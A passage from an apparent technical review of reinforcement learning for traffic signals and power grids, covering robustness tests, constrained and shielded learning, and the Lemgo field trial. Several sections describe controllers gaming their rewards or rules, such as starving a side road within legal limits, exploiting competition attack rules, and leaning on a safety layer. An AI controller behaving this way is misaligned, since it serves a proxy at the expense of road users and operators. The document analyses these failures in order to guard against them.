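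The comparison favors the method because the original controllers were trained only on even traffic. Pei and colleagues did not test controllers trained on a random mixture of the same eight patterns, so some or most of the gain may come from training on varied traffic rather than from picking the hardest traffic. The network that chose the traffic was also trained only against the original controllers, so it may have missed weaknesses that the improved controllers developed.

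### From RESCO to newer benchmarks

Methods can also fail to carry over from the tidy road networks on which researchers develop them. In 2021 Ault and Sharon, in *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control*, introduced RESCO, a set of SUMO scenarios based on Cologne and Ingolstadt. They compared two methods with reported state-of-the-art results, MPLight and FMA2C, with a simpler one in which each junction learns independently with a deep Q-network. On artificial grids like those in the original publications, both leading methods performed roughly as reported. On the German roads, the simpler method had a shorter average delay, in seconds, in all six scenarios:

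| Scenario | Independent deep Q-networks | MPLight | FMA2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cologne, one junction | 26 | 29 | 30 |
| Cologne, corridor | 24 | 84 | 25 |
| Cologne, district | 22 | 60 | 33 |
| Ingolstadt, one junction | 21 | 28 | 25 |
| Ingolstadt, corridor | 31 | 48 | 49 |
| Ingolstadt, district | 60 | 78 | 90 |

MPLight uses one shared network for all its junctions, and Ault and Sharon suspect that this fails when the junctions differ. The simpler method it was compared with also received more information about the traffic, but giving MPLight the same information usually did not help. Ault and Sharon's benchmark, RESCO, showed that the methods depended on neat road layouts. It did not test how a trained controller copes with change, because the controllers trained on the same roads where they were tested.

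*Sim2Signal* tests controllers trained in one simulator, CityFlow, by running them in another, SUMO, which stands in for the real world. Al Rafi and colleagues first calibrated the two simulators so that average travel times differed by no more than about 19 seconds, then changed one thing at a time. The resulting losses reached hundreds or thousands of seconds.

The worst losses came when a signal change took effect 20 to 60 seconds after the controller chose it. This was one of the easiest problems to fix, by predicting what the traffic would be when the change took effect. Broken detectors caused the smallest typical loss of the sensing problems, but even the best remedy for them sometimes made performance worse. Congested networks generally had the largest losses and improved the most with the remedies.

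Newer results still do not show an advantage for the specialised methods. Al Rafi and colleagues compared a plain deep Q-network with PressLight, which uses pressure to coordinate junctions, and found that neither was consistently more robust. They ran each setting only once, so small differences between remedies may be due to chance, and they left out pedestrians.

### Domain randomisation and meta-learning

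Domain randomisation varies the simulator during training so that the real world resembles one more variation. In every episode, Al Rafi and colleagues varied driving behaviour by drawing new values for acceleration, braking, vehicle length and the gaps between cars. The method needs no data from the real site, and in their study it recovered about as much performance as another method that used 100 episodes from the stand-in for the real world.

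Turnau, Da and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation*, attribute the gap between simulated and real signals mainly to such dynamics, because most controllers receive simple counts or delays rather than camera images. The *Sim2Signal* results suggest that varying the dynamics alone is not enough, since late signal changes did more damage and poor sensing can do as much damage.

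The designer also has to choose what to vary and how far. Al Rafi and colleagues trained with detector failure rates of 10 to 30 per cent, so tests at 50 and 70 per cent lay outside the training range. Training on wider variation takes longer. In the robustness study, training on three demand patterns took about 1,250 episodes to level off, compared with fewer than 500 for one. Wider variation can also reduce performance on an ordinary day, although the loss on pattern A was small.

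Meta-learning prepares a controller to adapt to new conditions with little data. MetaLight repeatedly adapts its controller to different traffic patterns and adjusts the starting network so that a few updates are enough. Training that network took about two and a half hours, and each adaptation took two minutes, compared with two hours to train an ordinary controller from scratch.

This speed reduces accuracy. Each update of a value-based method relies on the estimate for the next state, so information about a later reward travels back roughly one decision per update, and a few updates may not carry it far enough. Taschin and colleagues found that travel times improved with up to three updates and worsened with more. Adaptation also needs recorded traffic from the new conditions, so it cannot help the first drivers who reach a closed road.

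### Line outages and simulated opponents

A grid controller needs tests with lines out of service, since operators must already meet the N-1 standard. Zetto and colleagues' best controller survived 98.4 per cent of the steps in month-long scenarios it had not trained on. This result shows that the controller did not merely memorise its training weeks, but the scenarios used the same 14-substation grid, so it does not show how the controller would handle a changed one.

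*Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a harsher test on a similar grid. The researchers raised the load by 25 per cent, started each run with one to five lines disconnected, and added an opponent that could disconnect heavily loaded lines at every step. The learned controller scored 95 for survival when one line was disconnected at the start and 99 when five were. With no controller, the scores were 70 and 1. Losing more lines should make the task harder, so the learned controller's higher score with five lines disconnected needs to be explained before an operator relies on the controller.

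The survey by van der Sar and colleagues found that training against an opponent can weaken a controller when no opponent is present. A simulated opponent also follows rules, which a controller can exploit. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller entered in a competition on a 118-substation grid with three regions. Under the competition's rules, an attack on a region could not begin if any line that could be attacked there was already disconnected. The controller therefore kept one such line disconnected in each region whenever loads allowed. Over 764 test runs, this reduced the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 and increased the number of completed runs from 679 to 706.

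People, rather than a training process, came up with this strategy, but a learned controller rewarded for survival would have the same incentive to use it. A storm or a real attacker is not bound by the competition's rule and would hit a grid with up to three fewer lines in service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues similarly say that their attack counts measure exposure rather than the ability to withstand an attack.

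The controller also faced an accidental mismatch between simulators. On the team's own computers, it updated its estimates of how power would reroute whenever the topology changed, but on the competition platform the same code kept using estimates for the original topology. The controller still completed 189 of the 208 final scenarios, but an operator would want to find such a difference before installing it.

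### When a shift breaks the proxy

A proxy that matched the true objective in training can stop matching it when conditions change. Suppose a signal gives green to the approach with the longer measured queue, and its side-road sensor counts at most seven cars, as in the earlier example. In training, the side-road queue never exceeds five cars, so the measured queue always equals the real one and every check passes. Then a diversion puts 30 cars on the side road. The sensor still reports seven, so the controller gives green to the main road, where ten cars are waiting.

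That controller is still following a rule that used to work. If staff retrain it on the diverted traffic with a reward based on the measured queue, it can learn the permanent red described earlier. Any method that adapts a controller using the old reward, including meta-learning, carries this risk, so a remedy for distribution shift can lead to specification gaming.

Hot, still weather reduces the current that a power line can safely carry. A reward that compares load with a fixed limit may track the danger well in mild weather. But in a heatwave, a line at 94 per cent of that limit could already be overloaded, and a controller that acts only above 95 per cent would do nothing.

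The robustness study observed a mild case. Its reward was minus the total delay of all vehicles. On pattern A, the three-pattern controller cut delay by 30 per cent for northbound left turns and 23 per cent for southbound left turns. On pattern D, where only 60 cars an hour made each of those turns, their delays were slightly longer than under actuated control. The study attributes this to the reward, because one based on total delay can give low priority to movements with few cars.

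Al Rafi and colleagues also scored controllers on objectives missing from their training reward, such as carbon emissions and near-collisions. On every network, the controllers did worse than one trained on the real objective. Two of the three remedies typically did worse than no remedy. The third estimated the hidden weights from trial runs and did better, partly because it could always keep the original policy.

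### A test matrix for buyers

A city or grid operator could require results for each row below before accepting a controller. The figures come from the experiments above and are starting points, which local records should replace where they exist.

| Change | Tests for a traffic signal | Tests for a grid controller |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of demand | Match days, school holidays and short surges, with their measured distance from training | Demand and generation from a year not used in training |
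| Total demand | 30 per cent above training | 25 per cent above training |
| Dynamics | Driving in rain and snow; signal changes that take effect 20 seconds late | Lower line limits in hot weather; sudden loss of solar output |
| Sensors | 5 and 20 per cent of detectors stuck at zero; detection range cut to 20 metres | Missing, frozen and delayed load readings |
| Layout | A closed lane; a blocked exit | Each line out in turn, then pairs of lines; planned maintenance |
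| Simulator | A second simulator, calibrated to the same site | A second power-flow program; opponents with different attack rules |
| Combinations | A surge while detectors are broken | A heatwave during maintenance |

The sensor tests are not extreme. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 motorway detectors in which a quarter reported no data at all.

Each test should also run the conventional controller, first with its current settings and then with settings optimised for the new conditions. The first comparison shows whether the learned controller would improve on what the operator has, and the second shows whether the operator could do as well at lower cost by updating the existing controller's settings.

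The supplier should report the worst runs as well as the average, and include measures outside the reward, such as the longest red on any approach or the number of customers cut off. A few runs are not enough. When Krame Kadurha and colleagues compared two choices of lines to keep open on ten scenarios, the alternative scored 16.5 points higher in one phase of the competition and 4.2 points lower in the next. The operator should also keep some scenarios secret so that nobody can tune the controller to them. Passing every test would still not replace a field trial, such as the one in Lemgo, Germany.

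A controller that fails the test in one row may still be usable if the operator can detect those conditions and switch to the fallback controller in time. A signal that works with 5 per cent of its detectors broken but not with 20 per cent would need a fault monitor with a threshold between the two. The operator should also test the monitor and the switchover.

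## Keeping exploration and actions within safe limits

A controller that passes every test can still choose a dangerous action in an untested situation, and a controller that is still learning will choose many. Engineers therefore limit what controllers can do. Penalties during training only discourage dangerous actions, while action masks and safety layers can rule them out if the rules and predictions they rely on are correct. Even then, a controller can still game its reward through actions the rules allow.

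### Learning without experiments on live equipment

Al Rafi and colleagues trained each signal controller for 200 simulated hours before adapting it to new conditions. At a real junction, that would take more than eight days, and the controller would manage traffic badly for much of that time. The harm would be far greater on a power grid, where the controller described earlier that was still failing after 5,000 training episodes would have caused thousands of blackouts.

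Trial and error in one system can also harm another. *District Cooling System Control for Providing Operating Reserve* (Yu, Hui and colleagues, 2021) studies plants that cool several buildings and reduce their power use when the grid operator needs reserve. Such a plant can draw up to 100 megawatts. If an experiment during training causes it to reduce its power use by less than agreed, the grid may become unstable. When full cooling resumes, a surge in demand can strain the grid again.

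Most designers therefore train in simulation, despite its errors. Another option is to learn from logs of what an existing controller did and what followed. This requires no experimenting, but the logs cover only what that controller tried. If a signal has never given the side road more than 20 seconds of green, its logs contain no evidence about 40. The learning algorithm will still estimate how well 40 seconds would work, and if that estimate is too high, the new policy will choose 40 seconds. So these methods usually keep the policy close to the logged behaviour, much as the penalty in the merge experiment kept cars close to human driving.

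A controller can also learn on real equipment if it explores only among actions predicted to be safe. Yu and colleagues designed a layer that adjusts unsafe control signals during training so that a cooling plant meets its commitment to the grid. They tested it in simulation on a model of a real plant. The safety of this approach depends on the predictions, which are likely to be least reliable in conditions in which the equipment has rarely operated.

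*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, one learning method breaks its limits only during an initial estimation phase, so the total violation stops growing after that. But a grid operator could not accept even these early violations on live equipment if they might cause a blackout.

### Penalties and Lagrange multipliers

The simplest way to discourage violations is to penalise them in the reward. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) does this with hard limits on voltage and line current, by minimising

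$$J = J_{\text{op}} + \kappa J_{\text{safe}}$$

where $J_{\text{op}}$ is the operating cost, $J_{\text{safe}}$ is a weighted total of violations, and $\kappa$ sets how much violations matter. This makes training smoother, but the controller can now trade a violation for a lower operating cost.

Suppose a side road should never wait at red for more than two minutes, and training can find three policies:

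| Policy | Reward per day | Reds longer than two minutes, per day |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 |
| B | 94 | 4 |
| C | 90 | 0 |

With a penalty of 0.2 points for each long red, policy A scores best, at 96. Policy B scores best if the penalty is between 0.375 and 1, and policy C if it is above 1. A designer would not know these thresholds in advance.

A constrained problem states the limit separately. The aim is to maximise the reward $J_R$ while keeping the average number of violations, $J_C$, at or below a limit $c$. The usual method introduces a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as an adjustable penalty:

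$$\mathcal{L} = J_R - \lambda (J_C - c), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta (J_C - c)\right)$$

Training searches for the policy that maximizes $\mathcal{L}$, then updates $\lambda$ with step size $\eta$. The penalty rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays below it.

With a limit of five long reds a day and $\eta = 0.01$, training starts at $\lambda = 0$ and picks policy A, which exceeds the limit by 15, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.15 a round. After three rounds $\lambda$ reaches 0.45, and training switches to policy B. Policy B is one long red below the limit, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.01 a round until training picks policy A again. From then on, training alternates between one round of A and fifteen of B. The average is exactly five long reds a day, but every sixteenth round has 20 a day.

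Real training changes the policy more gradually, but the limit still applies only to the average, and only once training has settled. Setting the limit to zero does not make it a hard rule. Since $J_C$ can never fall below zero, $\lambda$ can never decrease, and it keeps growing as long as violations occur. A zero limit may have contributed to the poor results Marchesini and colleagues had with constrained grid controllers.

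Satheesh and Powell (2025), in *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control*, had better results with signals. They simulated networks in Hangzhou, Jinan and New York, limiting how long a light could stay green and how many times in a row the controller could skip a phase or a light. On average, their method earned 12.6 per cent more reward than a similar algorithm with a fixed penalty, and it had the fewest violations in almost every test. But in Hangzhou, with the limit on skipped lights, it let through about 14 per cent fewer cars than a method in which each junction learned independently.

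These limits, as defined, leave loopholes. Satheesh and Powell average violations over every light at every junction, so in Hangzhou, with 16 junctions of 12 lights each, a light that the controller always skips adds only about half a percentage point to the average. The skip counts rise only when the phase changes, so a controller that never changed phase would satisfy both skip limits. The limit on green time rules that out, but alone it would allow a controller to alternate between two main-road phases forever. With all three limits together, the method's advantage in reward over independent learning shrank to 0.2 per cent.

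Constrained methods also left some violations in power-station scheduling. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) tested several on limits such as how long a station must stay on and how fast its output may change. Most cut violations sharply within about 100 rounds of training, but every method the paper describes still had some at the end.

### Action masks and safety layers

An action mask removes forbidden actions before the controller chooses. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) sets $S(s,a)$ to 1 if action $a$ is safe in situation $s$ and to 0 otherwise. The policy $\pi$ then becomes

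$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\, S(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\, S(s,a')}$$

If the policy gives three phases probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the mask blocks the first, the other two probabilities are rescaled to 0.6 and 0.4. If the mask blocks every phase, the controller needs a default action.

A safety layer checks each action the policy chooses and replaces it if it fails the check. In one version in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the policy ranks several actions and the layer uses the highest-ranked safe one. When the action is a continuous value, such as the output of a power station, the layer can move it to the nearest safe value. Later field tests with cars and cooling plants also used fixed limits of this kind.

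| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | Nothing | The penalty outweighs the gain from every violation |
| Lagrange multiplier | An average within the limit | Training has settled, and conditions stay the same |
| Action mask | The controller never chooses a forbidden action | The rules and sensor readings are right, and a safe action exists |
| Safety layer | No action that fails the check reaches the equipment | The check is accurate, and a safe replacement exists |

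Masks and layers can both be too strict, discarding good actions, or too loose, letting dangerous ones through.

### Limits at a junction

Signal rules are easy to express as a mask. If the policy chooses among whole phases, it cannot combine conflicting greens. During the minimum green, the mask allows only the current phase. During the clearance time, when the lights are yellow or all red, it allows no new green. Once a road has waited for the maximum red, the mask allows only a change towards that road's green. Two roads can reach the maximum together, so the mask has to force the first change early enough to serve both.

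A designer can also limit what the policy controls. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, the controller sets only the length of each green light, and the yellow light is fixed at three seconds.

*Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2021) introduced LemgoRL, which simulates a junction in Lemgo, Germany, and uses a logic unit as a safety layer to enforce legal and safety requirements. When the policy selects a forbidden phase, the unit keeps the current phase or moves to the next allowed one, according to *Bridging the Reality Gap of Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control* (2023).

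Signal cabinets normally also contain a hardware conflict monitor, which works independently of this software. It checks the power going to the lamps and switches the junction to flashing signals if two conflicting greens appear together. This protects road users from conflicting greens even if the mask has a bug, but the monitor does not react to a green that is unfair or a red that lasts too long.

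A controller can become less efficient when it has to follow rules that were missing from its training. Al Rafi and colleagues trained controllers that could switch between any phases, then enforced American signal rules only in the test. Some of their settings forbade about 43 per cent of phase changes, and the signal kept its current phase whenever the controller requested a forbidden one. Journeys took longer, although most of the other changes in the study harmed performance more. Masking the forbidden phases, so that the signal used the policy's highest-ranked permitted phase, reduced the performance loss with all three training methods they tried.

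### The masking study

Müller and Sabatelli (2022), in *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, compared a mask with a safety layer at the simulated Lemgo junction. The junction has eight phases, including one that is red for everybody. A graph records which phase may follow which, and when. One phase with a pedestrian green has to last at least 10 seconds so that people can cross, and traffic on one road has to clear during an all-red phase before the crossing road gets a green.

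Three controllers were trained with PPO on the same reward, which penalised queues, stops, and waits by drivers and pedestrians. The first had a safety layer, the second had a mask with the same safety rules, and the third had a mask that also barred phase changes likely to annoy drivers.

At one point in training, the main road emptied and the controller turned every light red to prepare for giving the side road a green light. New cars arrived on the main road during the all-red phase, which lasted six seconds or more, and the controller gave the main road green again. This was annoying for drivers on the side road, who saw the main road stop but got no green light themselves. Müller and Sabatelli note that this might be the best way to maximise the reward, but that stress makes driving less safe.

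A penalty in the reward would need a weight for annoyance, which traffic measurements don't provide. The penalty would also be hard to learn from, because the controller's input includes the current phase but not the previous one. During the all-red phase, the input doesn't show which road has just had green. The mask keeps a record of past phases, so it can prevent the controller from returning green to that road.

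The table gives averages over all five training runs of each controller, with ten simulations per run:

| Measure | Safety layer | Mask, safety rules | Mask, safety and comfort rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average travel time | 53.9 s | 52.0 s | 52.8 s |
| Longest vehicle wait | 66.2 s | 54.2 s | 59.6 s |
| Longest pedestrian wait | 13.9 s | 18.1 s | 14.2 s |
| Total reward | −963 | −721 | −757 |
| Breaches of the safety rules | None, by design | None, by design | None, by design |

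The waits are averages over lanes and crossings. The mask's much higher reward comes mostly from more reliable training. Two of the five runs with the safety layer got stuck at a poor policy, while none of the masked runs did. Among the best three runs of each, the difference in reward was only 42 points.

With the safety mask, controllers earned a higher reward, partly by making pedestrians wait longer. A second of pedestrian waiting counted a quarter as much as a second of vehicle waiting, and the masked controllers learned to favour vehicles using only legal phase changes. The comfort rules brought pedestrian waits back down, perhaps by accident, but slightly reduced the reward because they gave the controller fewer options.

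### Limits on a grid

Whether a switching action is safe depends on the loads at that moment, so a fixed list of forbidden actions is not enough for a grid. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, used a layer that simulates each action one step ahead and blocks it if any line would exceed its limit. The table shows results on a small grid in runs of 200 steps, or just under 17 hours:

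| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Average peak load | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | No safety layer | 164 | 0.92 | – |
| Normal conditions | Safety layer | 188 | 0.89 | – |
| Line outage | No safety layer | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Line outage | Safety layer | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Line outage | Safety layer and two-level policy | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The layer tripled survival after an outage, but the average peak was still 14 per cent above the limit. According to the appendix, it replaces any action that would cause an overload with no action, which leaves in place any overload the outage has already caused. The layer rarely had to correct the two-level policy, whose upper level picks a goal for the topology.

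These figures come from 20 to 30 runs per test. The paper's main text describes the layer as looking for the safe action closest to the blocked one, which contradicts the appendix. On a larger grid, a policy without the layer also survived all 200 steps, with an average peak of 0.88, compared with 0.91 for the layer without the two-level policy.

A stricter layer would also simulate the loss of each line after the proposed action, as the N-1 standard requires. The 118-substation grid in RL2Grid has 186 lines, so each action would need up to 186 extra simulations. An operator could limit the work by checking only the few actions the policy ranks highest.

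Safety layers can also enforce voltage limits. *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025) compared such a layer with two methods that penalised violations in the reward. One of the penalty-based methods never quite eliminated small violations. The method with the safety layer learned faster and got closer to the best policy, because the layer corrected unsafe actions before they led to penalties. The layer's protection depends on how accurately it predicts voltages.

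### Depending on the safety layer

A policy that trains behind a safety layer can come to depend on it. Suppose the layer always replaces an unsafe action A with a safe action B, which earns 10 points. If the learning algorithm credits those points to A, the action the policy chose, then A looks as good as B. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* warns that unsafe choices can become part of the best policy in this way, so the layer has to stay on after training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) adds that a layer can turn many unsafe actions into the same safe one. Those unsafe actions all earn the same return, so the policy can't learn from the reward to prefer a nearly safe action to one far over the limit.

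A policy rewarded for throughput at a junction might never request green for the side road, because the safety layer forces a change after two minutes anyway. The side road therefore still gets its green in every test. If an engineer later raises the maximum red to five minutes, the side road will wait that long, and if the safety layer fails, the side road will get no green at all.

A policy's dependence on its safety layer need not reduce performance while the layer works. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a safety layer can perform as well as any safe policy if the same layer stays in place during use. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) also describes dependence as unproblematic under that condition. The layer then becomes part of the controller, so staff need to repeat the tests if they change it.

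Designers can also train the policy to need less correction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds a training term that rewards the policy for proposing actions close to the corrected ones. Testers can check whether a policy depends on the layer by counting corrections and by running the policy in simulation without the layer. In Malik's outage test, the layer blocked about one in seven of the ordinary policy's actions, which suggests that the policy relied heavily on it.

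A policy can also stay just within a limit without triggering a correction. Suppose the layer allows any action that keeps a line at or below 100 per cent, and the reward counts only operating cost. Redispatch would bring the line down to 90 per cent but costs money, so the policy does nothing and leaves the line at 99 per cent. If demand then adds 2 percentage points in the next five minutes, power stations may not be able to change their output fast enough to prevent an overload. Lowering the limit to 95 per cent provides a buffer, but the policy has the same incentive to stay just below 95. Simulating several steps ahead would help if the demand forecast is good.

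### Starving a side road within the rules

Suppose a main road has two lanes that are always full and together let one car through per second on green. A side road has one lane, which lets one car through every two seconds on green, and ten cars arrive there each minute. The maximum red is 120 seconds and the minimum green is 8 seconds. A controller that maximises throughput keeps the side road at red for the full 120 seconds, then gives it the minimum green, which lets four cars through. The controller stays within both limits, but only about 112 of the 600 cars that arrive on the side road each hour get through.

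A longer minimum green for a road with a long queue would help, as would a limit on the queue itself. Adding a fairness measure to the objective seems more general, but a controller can exploit that too. Al Rafi and colleagues first scored fairness by comparing how many cars got through from each approach. In gridlock hardly any cars got through, so the counts were almost equal, and a gridlocked policy scored better than a fair one. They fixed the objective by adding a penalty for waiting time.

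## Running learned signals at real junctions

Traffic signals controlled by reinforcement learning have rarely been used outside simulation. Müller's doctoral thesis, *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes industrial uses of the method as rare. One of its cases is a junction in Lemgo, in north-west Germany, where a learned policy controlled the lights in live traffic. Several other cities now have signals that they or their suppliers call AI. Most of these use a different method or one that nobody has publicly named, so they provide little evidence about reinforcement learning.

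### From simulator to street in Lemgo

The Lemgo project, KI4LSA, ran from early 2020 to August 2022 with about €1.2 million from the German transport ministry. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, a research institute, worked on it with the signal manufacturer Stührenberg, the town's utility company and the state road authority.

The team counted cars, lorries, buses, cyclists and pedestrians at a congested junction between 15:00 and 16:10, then reproduced that traffic in SUMO with small random variations. The policy chose one of seven phases every second, the interval at which German signal controllers normally work. It trained on 2,000 simulated rush hours, equivalent to 97 days of non-stop traffic, in about 90 minutes on a 32-core computer.

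*Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* compared a learned policy in simulation with a fixed plan that used the phase lengths from the junction's rush-hour program. Vehicles waited an average of 38 seconds under the learned policy and 96 under the fixed plan. Pedestrians waited 2 seconds instead of 16. However, average vehicle speed was 8 per cent lower under the learned policy.

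The reward in that simulation combined queue length with waiting times for vehicles and pedestrians. Müller (2024), in *KI zur Steuerung von Lichtsignalanlagen*, a set of slides about the field trial, gives a simpler one:

$$r_t = -(\alpha_1 T_{\text{vehicles}} + \alpha_2 T_{\text{pedestrians}})$$

Here $T$ is travel time, and the weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much each group counts. The slides don't give their values. In the earlier simulation, pedestrian waiting had a quarter of the weight of vehicle waiting. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *KI4LSA Künstliche Intelligenz für Lichtsignalanlagen* (2023), a white paper on bringing the system to other towns, describes the focus as shorter waits and queues for motor traffic. It mentions improvements for walking and cycling only as a possible extension.

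The junction's existing detectors could not supply the information the policy needed, so the team mounted cameras and radar on the signal masts. A computer in the roadside cabinet ran a neural network that the team had trained on about 6,400 daytime images to recognise cars, lorries, buses and two-wheelers in the camera images. The mast foundations ruled out permanent new cables, so the sensors used Wi-Fi. A 60 GHz connection kept dropping out, and 5 GHz was more stable.

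The learned policy sends a request for a phase to the junction's ordinary controller, which switches the lamps. The request goes through OCIT, a standard interface for German signal equipment. The safety layer described earlier runs separately in that controller and checks each request. This was a closed-loop deployment because no person approved the changes.

The original plan covered a street with ten sets of signals. The team equipped only one junction because each upgrade took so much work, according to Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's press release *Zukunft der Ampel wird weiter erforscht* (2022). The institute's director expected that equipping all ten would have brought larger gains, but nobody has tested this on the street. A follow-up project, described in Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Project KISLEK*, developed control for linked junctions in Bremerhaven and planned to evaluate it in a simulator.

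The team calls Lemgo the world's first real junction run by reinforcement learning. The claim seems fair for a policy that chooses the phases itself, although software in Richardson, Texas, had already used reinforcement learning to tune some of its own settings. Before the street test, Müller warned in Fraunhofer's *Traffic lights controlled using artificial intelligence* that the simulated traffic did not exactly match reality and that the policy would need adjusting. *Bridging the Reality Gap of Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control* later studied domain randomisation as a way to narrow that gap.

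### Queues beyond the cameras' view

In the field, vehicles' travel time was about 10 per cent shorter under the learned policy, averaged over nine comparisons. Each comparison matched a period of learned control with a period of conventional control in very similar traffic. The periods lasted one to several hours and had medium or heavy traffic.

The team measured these travel times with the cameras, which miss any time spent queuing beyond their view. Suppose a driver used to spend 20 seconds in a queue out of view and then 40 seconds in view. If a new policy changes these to 30 and 36 seconds, the measured time falls by 10 per cent, but the whole trip takes 66 seconds instead of 60.

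In the Lemgo simulator, the detectors covered 45 metres on three approaches and 30 on the fourth, enough for about six queuing cars in a lane. A policy could learn to exploit this limited coverage, as in the earlier example of sensors that covered only part of a side-road queue.

Müller's team therefore also checked Google travel-time data, which comes from vehicles on the road, for 300 metres in each direction, enough for more than 40 queuing cars per lane. Travel times fell there too, which is good evidence that the learned policy had not simply moved the queue out of the cameras' view. The slides don't give the size of the reduction. The check also covered only those 300 metres, and *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* warns that clearing one junction faster can put more pressure on the next.

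The published field results cover only vehicles. The camera software had no category for pedestrians, and Google's data came from vehicles, so the two-second pedestrian wait comes only from simulation. This is a serious gap because the reward trades pedestrians' time against drivers', so the policy could have shortened drivers' trips by making pedestrians wait longer.

The project had planned to evaluate the improvement with commuters and residents, according to Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Project KI4LSA*. The white paper mentions only the impressions of project members, who found the shorter phases in light traffic more pleasant. The press release also reports simulation results of 15 to 20 per cent less noise and pollution and up to 20 per cent fewer stops.

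### What nine comparisons can show

If the learned policy made no difference, it would have a 1 in 512 chance of doing better in all nine comparisons. But the slides give only the average, and two or three very good results could produce a 10 per cent average even if the rest showed no effect.

*Deploying a Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control Algorithm* (Wang, Severino and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial at four junctions in Chattanooga, Tennessee, that gives some idea of how much such results vary. The trial used model predictive control, which calculates the best timings from a traffic model and involves no reinforcement learning. Delay between noon and 1 p.m. fell by 30, 30, 23 and 8 per cent on the four days, compared with the same weekdays a week earlier. If Lemgo's nine results varied as much, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 8 percentage points, so the true reduction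 there could be from 2 to 18 per cent.

That calculation assumes the team chose the periods before seeing the travel times, which the slides do not confirm. It also assumes the nine comparisons are independent. If several came from the same week of good weather, there are fewer than nine independent comparisons.

Even a precise result would not show that learning caused the improvement. The learned policy had cameras and radar that the conventional program was not designed to use. An ordinary vehicle-actuated controller connected to the same sensors might have achieved part of the 10 per cent. The white paper also states that conventional programs fit the traffic less well over time unless engineers update them, but it does not give the date of Lemgo's last update. Still, a comparison with the junction's own control is more useful than one with a simple fixed-time plan, which *Evaluating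 the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* identifies as the usual benchmark in this research.

Nine comparisons also reveal little about rare failures. If they averaged two hours each, the learned policy ran for 18 hours, and a fault that occurs once every 100 hours would have about a one-in-six chance of appearing.

The white paper predicts that the benefit will shrink as a junction approaches its capacity and that every junction will need its own training. It recommends retraining as traffic changes, but the project did not work out how to do this. Five other towns discussed adopting the system. Four of them had signals from other manufacturers at the junctions they considered, and the team had not tested the system's compatibility with any of those signals. None of the five towns had its own AI expertise.

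The white paper predicts that learned control would strongly favour the busy directions on a road that carries diverted traffic. It counts this as an advantage, though drivers on the quieter roads could face longer waits.

### Disputed priorities in Hamm and Essenbach

In July 2023 the German city of Hamm switched on a signal meant to favour cyclists and pedestrians. Cameras detect them, and the system calculates when they will reach the junction so that it can give them green first. According to the insurer ERGO, it can recognise a cyclist 70 metres away and extend the green for a large group, such as a school class.

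The city was still largely satisfied in the spring of 2024. Frank's *KI im Verkehr* reports that the signal began to cause trouble in November, when cars queued a long way back in the evening traffic and drivers complained. The city decided to replace the AI with a conventional program from 15:30 to 17:30. One suspected cause was nearby roadworks, which had diverted traffic to the junction. heise online's *AI traffic lights in Hamm to work without AI in the afternoon* reports that the city planned to restore the AI in the afternoons after the roadworks ended and new tests were done.

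A second crossing in Hamm, which opened in April 2024, at first held cars at red even with no pedestrian in sight. That helped nobody and looks like an ordinary fault, which the city has reportedly fixed. The evening tailbacks are harder to classify, because long waits for drivers are a predictable result of favouring everyone else.

The heise report does not describe the system as reinforcement learning, and nothing in it suggests that a policy had learned to exploit a reward. But the dispute would have been much the same if one had. The city had decided to put cyclists and pedestrians first without, as far as the report shows, deciding how much extra delay for drivers was acceptable. When the delay grew, that question was decided for two hours a day in response to complaints. The report gives no figures for the tailbacks or for the time cyclists and pedestrians saved, so readers cannot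 tell which side had the better case.

The override was also slow. The city had ordered the change but could not yet say exactly when it would happen, because someone first had to reprogram the system.

Drivers in Essenbach, Bavaria, made similar complaints about a signal from the same supplier, Yunex. heise online's *AI traffic lights in Essenbach annoy drivers* reports residents' descriptions of long reds on the side streets when nothing is coming on the other road. The state official in charge replied that the signal was working as intended, since its priority was safety rather than traffic flow, but also that it needed time to learn. The long reds should get shorter if they result from incomplete learning, but not if they are intended.

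Some Essenbach residents now take shortcuts to avoid the junction. This would reduce the delay measured there, so an evaluation limited to the junction could wrongly count their detours as an improvement. The official also said that full AI control was technically possible but had no legal basis, so the signal uses camera detection and preset programs.

### The earlier trial in Richardson, Texas

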